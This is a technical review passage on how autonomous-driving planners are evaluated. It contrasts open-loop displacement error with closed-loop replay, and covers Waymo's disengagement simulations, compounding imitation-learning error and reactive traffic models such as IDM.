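A planner can stay close to the recorded path without any camera or lidar data, so nearness to that path doesn't measure driving ability. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small neural network that produces a 3-second plan from only 21 numbers: the car's position and heading over the past four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which processes images from all around the car.

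Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one group at a time, and the results show where the accuracy comes from.

| Inputs to the network | Average error |
|---|---|
| Past path only | 0.97 m |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 m |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 m |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 m |

Following common practice, the researchers derived the command from where the car went next in the recording. For example, "left" means that the car moved more than 2 m to the left over the next 3 seconds. Part of the improvement in the last row therefore comes from giving the planner information about the path it is scored against.

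The network collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues note that this is a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares, and at that resolution about 2% of the human driver's paths overlapped an obstacle, although the real car had hit nothing.

Li and colleagues removed the past path from the network's inputs because they suspected that a path driven by a human gave it an unfair advantage. Their version, which uses only the car's current motion and the command, had an average error of 0.35 m, still on a par with VAD. When they gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, yet its planning error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 m, so VAD was planning mostly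 from the car's speed even though it had cameras all around the car.

Because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, a rule that continues straight at the current speed has an average error of 0.83 m, better than some published policies that rely on cameras alone. However, 8.62% of that rule's paths cross the road edge, compared with 2.93% for Li and colleagues' network without cameras and 2.47% for VAD, which uses cameras. Cameras therefore help a little on this measure, which most papers left out.

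Both studies show that a low displacement error on nuScenes is weak evidence that a planner has interpreted the scene correctly. Neither shows that cameras are useless for driving, and Zhai and colleagues call their own network an impractical toy.

### The copycat problem

A planner that relies on its recent motion can fail by repeating what the driver just did. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and explain it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes, keeps braking, and accelerates when the light turns green. A model that repeats the driver's previous action is right at every moment except when the light changes, so it scores well both in imitation training and on recordings it has not seen. If it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever.

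This barely raises displacement error. Suppose a log covers a 30-second wait with a plan every half-second, 60 plans in all, and the last plan starts as the human pulls away at 2 m/s². A planner that always plans to stay still makes no error until its 3-second plans begin to overlap the departure. The last plan has an ADE of 3.8 m, and the few before it have less. The average over the 60 plans is 0.14 m, which would be lower than the error of every policy in the nuScenes comparisons.

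Open-loop replay also hides a copycat model's weakness once the car is moving. At each new frame, the log supplies the human's latest speed and position, so the model can continue an acceleration that the human started. In closed loop, it could continue only its own motion.

Wen and colleagues experimented on six simulated robots, none of them a car. They measured how well a simple predictor could guess the next action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the learned controllers were more predictable than the experts they imitated, and the more predictable they were, the worse they tended to perform. Some never started to move. The researchers also describe earlier imitation work in which giving a model past observations as well as the current one improved its accuracy on unseen recordings but made its actual behaviour worse.

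Dauner and colleagues found the same pattern with driving software. They trained a small planner on the car's current state alone, then added two seconds of its past motion. The open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38. Adding the centre line of the route as another input prevented most of that fall, which suggests that a model relies most on its past motion when it has few other inputs.

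### Small errors that do not stay small

Scoring a planner this way also assumes that one which is nearly right at every recorded moment would drive nearly as well as the human. Errors never add up in open-loop replay, so testing this assumption requires letting the same planner drive.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) used the CARLA simulator to compare models' steering error on recorded drives with how well they drove. The researchers trained 45 models, varying the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the depth of the network and the training method. Each model predicted a steering angle from an image, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers saved each model at 11 points in its training, measured each saved version's steering error on recorded drives, and then had it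 attempt 25 trips through a simulated town. The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 (in absolute value) between squared steering error and the share of trips completed. They calculated it on the half of the models with the lowest steering error. Leaving out the worst half usually weakens a correlation, but the result is fairer than a figure for all the models because a developer chooses among the good ones.

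Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake lasting about a second can end a trip while hardly changing the average error over hours of driving.

Two changes made the offline test more informative. The first was to add images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, which show roughly what the car would see if it had turned off course. This raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because the added images test whether a model can recover, which it has to do constantly when it drives the car itself. The second was to count how often the steering was off by more than 10% of the correct angle. This measure picked out the best-driving model in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 of 12 for squared error. Adding up the errors over successive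 moments did no better than plain absolute error, even though it ought to catch a steady drift.

Codevilla and colleagues scored steering angles, so their figures don't transfer directly to ADE. The figures for paths come from Dauner and colleagues, who ran planners in nuPlan's three modes on 1,118 scenarios. nuPlan's open-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines ADE, FDE and heading errors over 8 seconds.

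| Planner | How it plans | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | small network given the route's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned, from a graph of lanes | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| UrbanDriver | learned, from map and object outlines | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned, from an image of the map, without the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
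| PDM-Closed | rules; simulates 15 options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | rules; follows the lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The open-loop ranking is close to the reverse of the closed-loop ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between the first and last columns of scores. Dauner and colleagues describe a scenario that explains some of this. IDM chose a different lane from the human and drove along it without trouble, but the choice lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open planned along the human's lane, accumulated small errors once it was driving, and left the road.

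They also showed that a planner's open-loop score can rise while its driving stays the same or gets worse. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its normal value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54. They then built a hybrid planner. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, so the hybrid kept PDM-Closed's first 2 seconds and used a network to shift the later positions towards where a human would probably be. Its open-loop score was 84, twice PDM-Closed's, although the car made exactly the same manoeuvres. An earlier version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked planners by the average of all three scores.

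### What replaced displacement error

Few researchers now dispute these findings. *LaWanle* (2026) calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results well documented, and Guan and colleagues conclude that displacement scores alone give limited evidence of safe driving. Benchmark designers have changed what they measure. NAVSIM, which KE:SAI's researchers helped to create, held its first challenge in 2024 and scores a short rollout of each plan for safety, comfort and progress. A simplified version of its score gives KE:SAI's swerve 0 and its slowdown 0.70. Waymo's benchmark ranks entries by the Rater Feedback Score.

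In September 2026 KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab announced a challenge on the simulator AlpaSim, which runs a full closed loop with newly rendered images and uses no displacement error. They complained that NAVSIM entrants had begun adding a lot of complexity for marginal gains, and that a policy could score well there while being too slow or too large to run in a car. Entries in the new challenge must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory, and the target speed is ten plans a second.

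### Where displacement error is still useful

Displacement error is still a good way to find where two versions of a planner behave differently, which requires no assumption about the human driver. The same formula works with the old version's plan in place of the recorded path. This is better than comparing each version's ADE, because the difference between the two ADEs can never exceed the distance between the plans and may be far smaller. If one version plans 0.9 m to the left of the human and the other 0.9 m to the right, their ADEs are identical even though their plans are 1.8 m apart.

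Distance from the human path is also more informative within one family of models than across designs. Sun and colleagues found that larger errors went with more added dangers among a single planner's plans, but that the link was weaker when they compared planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Waymo. A rise in ADE after a small code change is therefore a fair reason to investigate.

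A fall in ADE is less reassuring, even within a family of models. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of further-trained variants of openpilot's driving model. The variant with longer imitation training had the lowest displacement error in its family. Each change added between 3 and 18 scenes that scored zero for an at-fault failure, and longer imitation training added the most. Its effect on the overall score was too small to distinguish from noise, so the result is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the training did harm.

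Researchers disagree about how far ahead to measure. Dauner and colleagues would limit the comparison to about 2 seconds, the part of the plan that nuPlan's controller uses. Reasonable drivers have little time to diverge in that span. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² is 1 m behind a recorded car that holds its speed after 1 second, 4 m behind after 2 and 16 m behind after 4. For spotting danger, Sun and colleagues found that errors over 5 seconds matched their annotators' judgements better than errors over 3, because many mistakes, such as ending up in the wrong lane or heading for an obstacle, only become visible late in a plan. Engineers can follow both recommendations by using a short horizon to check how precisely a new version steers and brakes, and a longer one to find scenes where it plans a different manoeuvre from the driver's.

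## How closed-loop replay shows what the software would have done

Closed-loop replay makes the planner drive on from its own mistakes, starting at whatever moment in the log the engineer picks.

### One cycle, step by step

The simplest kind of closed-loop replay works on object lists. In the design that Applied Intuition describes, perception first runs in open loop on the raw sensor data from the recorded path, and the tool extracts the detected road users. The planner then runs in closed loop on those detections.

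The detections need a correction first, because perception may report where objects are relative to the recorded ego. Suppose the recorded ego was at position $p$ with heading $\theta$ and detected an object at $q$ in its own frame, while the simulated ego is at $p'$ with heading $\theta'$. If $R(\theta)$ is the matrix that rotates a point through the angle $\theta$, the object's position relative to the simulated ego is

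$$q' = R(\theta')^{-1}\big(p + R(\theta)\,q - p'\big)$$

The simulator places the object on the map and recalculates its position relative to the simulated ego. For example, if the recorded ego detected a parked van 30 m ahead and 2 m to the right, and the simulated ego is 6 m further back, 0.5 m further left and points 2° further left, the van is now 35.9 m ahead and 3.8 m to the right. The 2° heading difference causes 1.3 m of the 1.8 m sideways change, so a small heading error matters a lot for distant objects.

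The planner receives the shifted list and the simulated ego's speed, and returns a trajectory. The controller compares that trajectory with the simulated car's current state and chooses a steering angle $\delta$ and an acceleration $a$. A vehicle model then calculates where these inputs move the car.

The usual choice for planning research is the kinematic bicycle model, which nuPlan also uses. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) gives its equations for a point at the centre of the rear axle:

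$$\dot x = v\cos\theta \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the position, $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. A fourth equation, $\dot v = a$, updates the speed using the controller's acceleration $a$. In a tenth of a second, a car with a 3 m wheelbase travelling at 10 m/s with its front wheel turned by 2° moves 1 m forward and turns by 0.67°. The simulated ego starts the next cycle from this new pose. The simulator advances the log by the same tenth of a second, shifts the next frame's detections to the new pose, and runs the planner again.

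The shifted list leaves out anything that was outside the recorded car's view. If a parked van hid a pedestrian from the recorded car, the pedestrian is missing from the list even when the simulated car would have had a clear view.

### When the vehicle model and the replay can be trusted

*The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) notes that the simple bicycle model ignores pitch, roll and tyre slip. Without slip, the simulated car always goes where its front wheel points, which a real car may not do on a wet bend.

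*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) limits the simple model to sideways accelerations of at most half of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is gravity. The limit comes from comparing the steering required for a given curve in the simple model and in a much more detailed one. It is about 4.9 m/s² on a dry road with $\mu$ near 1, and about 2 m/s² on a slippery road with $\mu$ = 0.4. The 2° turn in the example above produces 1.2 m/s² at 10 m/s, well within both limits, but 2.6 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is too much for the slippery road. The model is suitable for ordinary lane-following but not for an emergency swerve, and engineers often want to simulate emergencies.

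Applied Intuition recommends testing the whole set-up by replaying parts of the log where nobody took over and confirming that the pose divergence stays small. The test needs to use the software version that drove the car, since a new version is supposed to drive differently. If the original version puts the simulated car a metre from its recorded position after five uneventful seconds, something in the simulation is wrong, perhaps the vehicle model or the timing of messages. Passing the test on calm stretches of road doesn't guarantee that the simulation is accurate during hard braking or swerving, where the vehicle model is weakest.

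### Recovering from its own deviations

Closed-loop replay tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Its last few plans may have left the car 40 cm off centre and pointing slightly the wrong way, and the next plan has to start from there.

*LaWanle* measured the difference on 269 turns at junctions, using simulators that also render new camera images. When the end-to-end policy garage planned from the recorded car's positions, the point 2 seconds ahead on its plan was more than 1 m from the human's path in only 2–3% of frames inside junctions. When garage drove on from its own positions, the share rose to 12%. The rise may be partly because a car already off the human's path needs less further deviation to exceed 1 m. But garage also failed close to half of the turns in that simulator, so the deviations were not harmless.

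The policies recovered from some errors before the junction. LaWanle's researchers started cars 25 m before it with a heading that was wrong by 3° or a speed that was wrong by 1 m/s, and the policies had removed these errors by 10 m before the junction. They were much worse at correcting errors inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and made another policy, WA-JEPA, fail 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. When the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, usually less than 2°, garage passed 7 of the 10 turns it had failed. Corrections of the same size in a random direction didn't fix any of them. These samples are small, but the comparison with random corrections is good evidence that the failures came from small heading errors that the policy did not correct.

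### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let $J$ be the total expected cost over those steps, where no single step costs more than 1. Then the policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

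$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

At an error rate of 0.001 per step, an open-loop test on 100 steps of the expert's drive (ten seconds at ten decisions a second) would find 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors on average. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the errors would add an average of 0.1 bad steps. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra bad steps, a hundred times as many.

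The square comes from errors that the policy never recovers from. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition that the policy is lost from its first error until the end of the run. With the numbers above, this gives an average of about 4.9 lost steps per run, roughly half the bound. The average is misleading because about 90% of the runs contain no error, while the other 10% lose around 51 steps each. A tester who watched five runs would most likely see nothing wrong.

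The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't, and that the cost of a step is capped, so the extra cost can't exceed $T$ whatever the formula gives. $T^2\epsilon$ is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the time. They also show that if the expert could take over after any single wrong action and recover at an extra cost of at most $u$, the policy's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u$ = 3, the bound in the example is 0.3 instead of 10.

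Driving has errors of both kinds. A car that drifts 20 cm within its lane can be back in the middle a second later, but a car that has left the road can't. The $\epsilon$ in the second formula also differs from the one in the first, because it is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Open-loop replay can't measure that rate because the policy doesn't control the car.

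The assumption that an action either matches or doesn't fits driving poorly, because steering angles are continuous. No policy reproduces a human's angle exactly, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 and the bound would be too loose to be useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth policy that always gives the same output for the same input can make errors that grow exponentially with time, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The growth stays limited if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, and the paper's simulations suggest that it helps if the policy commits to several actions at a time.

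Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic. They proved that, for a consistent expert, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows only linearly with time if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, is trained with the logarithmic loss and can in principle represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen with longer runs.

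The theory allows error to grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially, depending on conditions that are hard to check for a large driving model. It explains why a policy with a good open-loop score can still drive badly, but it can't predict how far a given policy will drift, so the drift has to be measured.

Some developers also train the policy on the situations it drifts into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the policy drives, an expert labels the right action for each situation the policy got into, and the policy trains on those labels too. LaWanle's researchers first trained openpilot's lane-keeping model on driving logs, then used a version of DAgger. The model passed 51% of the turns in the simulator AlpaSim after the first stage and 76% after the second. When they left out the examples from the policy's own driving, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points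 lower on three sets of turns.

### Waymo's what-if test after a disengagement

Closed-loop replay is mainly used to find out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Road records alone can't show this, and they make the software look safer than it is, because a good safety driver prevents collisions that would reveal its faults.

The most detailed public example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. It reports every real contact with another road user or object, however slight, and every contact that a simulation predicted would have happened if an operator had not taken over.

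For each disengagement, the simulator starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. Waymo's software then drives the simulated car for a few seconds. Waymo first checks whether the simulated car overlaps the recorded position of another road user at any moment. If there is no overlap, Waymo counts no contact.

An overlap may not mean that a collision would have happened on the road, because the recorded road users were responding to the operator's driving. If the simulated car slows where the operator did not, the replayed driver behind it will not brake and will run into it, as in the earlier braking example.

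When the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded movement, Waymo replaces that movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. When something violates the modelled person's expectations, such as a car ahead braking, they brake or swerve after a response time, within human limits. Waymo fitted its models to data on real collisions and near-collisions, with separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, among others. If the simulated car and the modelled road user still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates how severe it would be. These behaviour models are much easier to build than a model of traffic in general because they have to cover only the few seconds after a takeover.

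More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Disengagements include every time the automated mode was switched off, for any reason, and Schwall and colleagues write that only a tiny fraction were for safety. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often operators' safety interventions were needed. It also implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles.

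The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact only in simulation. In two of the real contacts, the operator had taken over beforehand, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover. Waymo used the simulated outcomes for these two, so its totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
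| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversed into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Nearly all the angled collisions appear only in simulation, including the most severe event in the study, in which another car turned left across the Waymo car's path. The real contacts alone would therefore suggest that the main problem was other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars. Angled collisions were probably rarer on the road because an operator can brake for a car that pulls out but can do little about being hit from behind at a red light.

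Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was driving at the time. Its engineers had already learned from the 2019 disengagements, so Schwall and colleagues thought that simulating with the newest version could give misleadingly good results. The figures therefore describe Waymo's software in 2019, not the version it was running when the study came out.

### How far to believe a simulated collision

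Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and the individual cases show why. In the head-on event, a car was driving the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result depends on the assumption that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react. In another event, a car cut in and braked hard for no visible reason, and the simulated contact happened at a relative speed of 1 mph. A slightly different braking model would have produced a near miss.

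Simulation can also miss collisions. Schwall and colleagues note that some events simulated without contact might have been real collisions, for instance if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment. Waymo's models give only one response to each situation, so they leave out these worse responses. The researchers suggest that assigning probabilities to a range of human responses would be an improvement.

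Applying the avoidance models only after the check finds an overlap biases the results, because the models can remove false collisions but can't detect missed ones. Suppose a cyclist drifts into the lane, the operator takes over and sounds the horn, and the cyclist moves back. In the replay, the cyclist still moves back even though the simulated car never sounds its horn. The check finds no overlap, so the event is counted in the 99.9%. The published figures don't show how many such cases there were.

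### Separating necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones

Closed-loop replay helps engineers decide whether a disengagement reveals a fault they need to fix. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's self-driving project, Waymo's predecessor, replayed takeovers in its simulator to find out what would have happened without them. In Applied Intuition's example of a car approaching the end of a traffic jam, the closed-loop run ends in a collision, so the takeover was necessary and the software has a real fault.

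Measuring how close the car was to a collision when the driver stepped in is not a reliable substitute for simulation. A common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) warns that a falling time to collision doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable, because the measure assumes constant speeds and a braking car's speed changes.

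A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a stationary queue, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², it can stop in 33 m, so it can wait 1.3 seconds before braking. A takeover at this point is necessary if the software would have waited longer than that, and unnecessary, though perhaps still wise, if the software was about to brake. The time to collision is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the software on from the moment of the takeover.

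"Unnecessary" shouldn't mean that the operator did anything wrong, since they had about a second to decide and no simulator. It also shouldn't mean that the software is fine whenever there is no contact. Waymo looks for near misses as well as collisions, and a run that misses a pedestrian by 20 cm is worth investigating.

### Checking a fix and keeping the event

Once an engineer has changed the software, the same piece of the log can test the change. Kodiak AI's *The virtual road ahead* describes a case in which one of its self-driving trucks was on the motorway between Dallas and Houston when a car suddenly pulled over from the middle lane and stopped on the hard shoulder. The truck correctly moved over to give it room, but late. Kodiak's engineers found that the perception software was making poor use of long-distance measurements and had not detected the manoeuvre until the car was already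 on the shoulder. They improved the software and replayed the event. The new version detected the car from further away and changed lanes earlier.

Open-loop replay would have shown the earlier detection, but closed-loop replay was needed to show that the planner used it. Kodiak then ran the new code on its wider set of scenarios and found no significant regressions elsewhere. Such comparisons have their own problems at scale.

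A fix that works on one event may not work on others, so engineers change the recording. Kodiak added an artificial vehicle in the middle lane so that the truck couldn't move over, and the software kept the truck in its lane and slowed it down instead. Applied Intuition also suggests changing the speed of other vehicles, adding noise to the sensor data or making a sensor fail halfway through. Kodiak builds an artificial scene instead of using re-simulation when the truck's new behaviour would make a real driver act very differently, or when engineers want to change the weather or the time of day.

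Afterwards the event goes into a library for testing later versions of the software. Waymo adds disengagements to its set of scenarios for this purpose, and Bach and colleagues did something similar for their predictive cruise control, assessing it automatically at regular intervals as the software changed. This takes little effort and catches old faults that come back. But a stored event gets easier over time, because engineers have seen it and the software may have been tuned to it. Waymo gave the same reason for keeping to its 2019 software.

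The result also depends on where the replay starts. If it starts two seconds before the takeover, the new version begins with a car that the old version had already put in trouble, perhaps at a speed the new one would never have chosen. It may then fail in a situation it would have avoided on the road. If the replay starts twenty seconds earlier, the new version can slow down in good time, but the simulated car also has more time to move away from the recording, which makes the recorded traffic around it less believable. Waymo's few seconds are suitable for testing what one particular version would have done next. For a new version, it may be worth running both starts and reviewing the event if the results disagree.

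## Recorded traffic that cannot react to the tested car

Replayed traffic causes false collisions when a recorded movement was a response to the car that recorded the log. Dragomir Anguelov describes an example in his MIT lecture, *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)*. A driver crossed only because the recording car had already passed. In simulation, the tested car drove more slowly, so the replayed crossing car hit it.

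A small change in the tested car's speed can cause a false collision in replay. Suppose the recorded car travelled at 10 m/s and reached the crossing point, 40 m away, after 4 seconds, and another driver crossed there at 6 seconds. New software that drives at 7 m/s reaches the point after 5.7 seconds, so at 6 seconds its front bumper is 2 m past the point and the rest of the car is still in the way. A real driver would have seen the slower car coming and waited. The log holds only the time and path of the original crossing, so the replayed driver still crosses at 6 seconds.

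Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed traffic makes real drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because a replayed car never gives way.

### How many collisions replay adds

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the effect by running the same scenes with replayed and with reactive traffic. AETHER is a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and renders new camera images and lidar data as the ego moves, so end-to-end policies can drive in it. They tested four policies (UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion) on 55 nuScenes scenes. With each kind of traffic, each policy drove each scene three times for up to 12 seconds, once from the recorded starting state and twice from a state shifted by up to 0.3 m sideways, 1.7° in heading and 1 m/s in speed. Four of TransFuser's replay runs failed for technical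 reasons, which left 656 pairs of runs with the same policy, scene and start.

In the reactive runs, each recorded vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until the ego or another vehicle blocks its way. The recorded vehicle then brakes, and catches up with its recorded timing once the way is clear. The simulator also adds vehicles when fewer than five moving ones are near the ego. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements in both sets of runs.

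The scoring rule counts a collision as the ego's fault unless the ego is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. The table shows how many runs had each kind of collision.

| Policy | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reactive traffic | Not at fault, replayed traffic | Not at fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
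| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the policy, and the tested car was not at fault in most of these collisions. Reactive traffic removed nearly all of the not-at-fault collisions. Under replay, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked abruptly (harder than 4 m/s²) in the preceding 2 seconds in only 6%. In a typical case, UniAD drove more slowly than the recorded car had, and the replayed car behind ran into it after 5.75 seconds. With reactive traffic, the car behind braked, and the run lasted the full 12 seconds.

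At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a difference of 4 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2 to +10. According to the paper's abstract, replay under-counts the collisions the ego causes. The data are consistent with that claim, but also with no change. If the rise is real, the added vehicles may account for some of it, since there are more vehicles for the ego to hit.

The four policies ranked in the same order in both modes, although adjacent policies' scores were too close to tell apart. Replay would have been good enough for choosing between these policies but a poor way to find out why they crash, because the tested car was not at fault in nearly two-thirds of the collisions that replay produced.

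Keeping the replayed traffic and ignoring collisions that are not the ego's fault works mainly for rear-end collisions. This rule would have given 113 at-fault collisions, not far from the 139 with reactive traffic, but some of the 113 may be collisions that no real driver would have caused. In Anguelov's example of such a collision, the ego would be counted at fault because it is moving and the other car comes from the side. The rule also ignores collisions in which the ego stops in the road for no reason and gets hit.

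### The Intelligent Driver Model

AETHER's reactive vehicles brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same formula that controls nuPlan's reactive cars. It gives a driver's acceleration $a$ from the driver's own speed $v$, the gap $g$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$a = A\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^4 - (d/g)^2\big) \qquad\qquad d = s_0 + \max\Big(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{A\,b}}\Big)$$

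Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The gap the driver wants, $d$, consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time $T$, and an extra amount when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. $A$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. Li and colleagues set $s_0$ to 2.5 m, $T$ to 1.2 seconds, $A$ to 2 m/s² and $b$ to 3 m/s².

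The formula prevents most rear-end collisions, but it doesn't reproduce how the recorded driver drove. In the earlier braking example, the follower held 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m. If 15 m/s is also the speed this driver prefers, the wanted gap is 2.5 + 15 × 1.2 = 20.5 m and the formula gives −2.1 m/s², so the modelled driver would brake before the ego had done anything. AETHER addresses this by letting two recorded vehicles ignore each other while both are within 1 m of their recorded timing.

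The formula also reacts too strongly when another car cuts in. If a car doing 9 m/s moves in 15 m ahead of the same driver, the desired gap jumps to 38.9 m and the formula gives a braking rate of 13 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on a dry road. It does not respond to the other car until the cut-in. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that nuPlan's IDM cars react mainly to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane.

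The formula also doesn't account for waiting for a gap in crossing traffic, so on its own it can't reproduce the driver in Anguelov's example. AETHER treats any vehicle on a car's recorded path as the vehicle ahead, so a crossing car will brake for an ego that is already in its way, but it won't wait for one that is still approaching. Anguelov similarly said in the lecture that agents with just a reaction time and a braking profile are useful but fall short in merges and lane changes.

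### Traffic models learned from logs

The alternative is to learn how people drive from the logs. Anguelov described training a neural network on recorded drives to predict a driver's next positions from the map, the traffic lights and the surrounding objects. Such a network can control other cars in a simulation, but its errors build up over time, as they do for a planner trained by imitation. Anguelov also showed much simpler agents, with a few dozen parameters or fewer, which engineers can make more aggressive or more cautious. He concluded in the lecture that developers needed "a menagerie of agents" for the time being.

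SimNet (2021) is an early learned model of this kind. Montali and colleagues classify it as pure imitation learning and note that its evaluation used displacement error and collision rate. Displacement error has the same weakness here as for planners, and a model can get a collision rate of zero by leaving every car parked.

Later models keep more of the recorded driver's intentions or borrow methods from language models. MIXSIM, as Waabi describes it, infers each driver's route from the recording and has a learned model drive that route, so a simulated car still turns where the recorded one did but can brake on the way. SMART, the model that Hagedorn and colleagues use, divides movement into 1,024 standard pieces and predicts the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. They run their version again every half-second, so the simulated drivers can respond to what the tested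 car has just done.

### Measuring realism

Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge compares models that simulate traffic. An entrant receives about one second of a recorded scene and returns 32 simulated versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The rules require the traffic model to be separate from the ego vehicle's model, so that other driving software could replace the latter. Both models must also receive the updated scene ten times a second instead of generating all 8 seconds in advance.

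The score asks how likely the recorded outcome was according to the simulations. It uses nine measures. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the road (distance to its edge and whether the vehicle left it). For each measure, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and looks up the share $p$ that fall into the same bin as the recorded value. If a driver was doing 12 m/s and an eighth of the simulated speeds are in that bin, $p$ is 0.125. The score for scenario $i$ and measure $j$ is an average over the $T$ recorded moments, and the realism score combines these over $N$ scenarios:

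$$m_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{ij}(t)\right) \qquad\qquad \text{realism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

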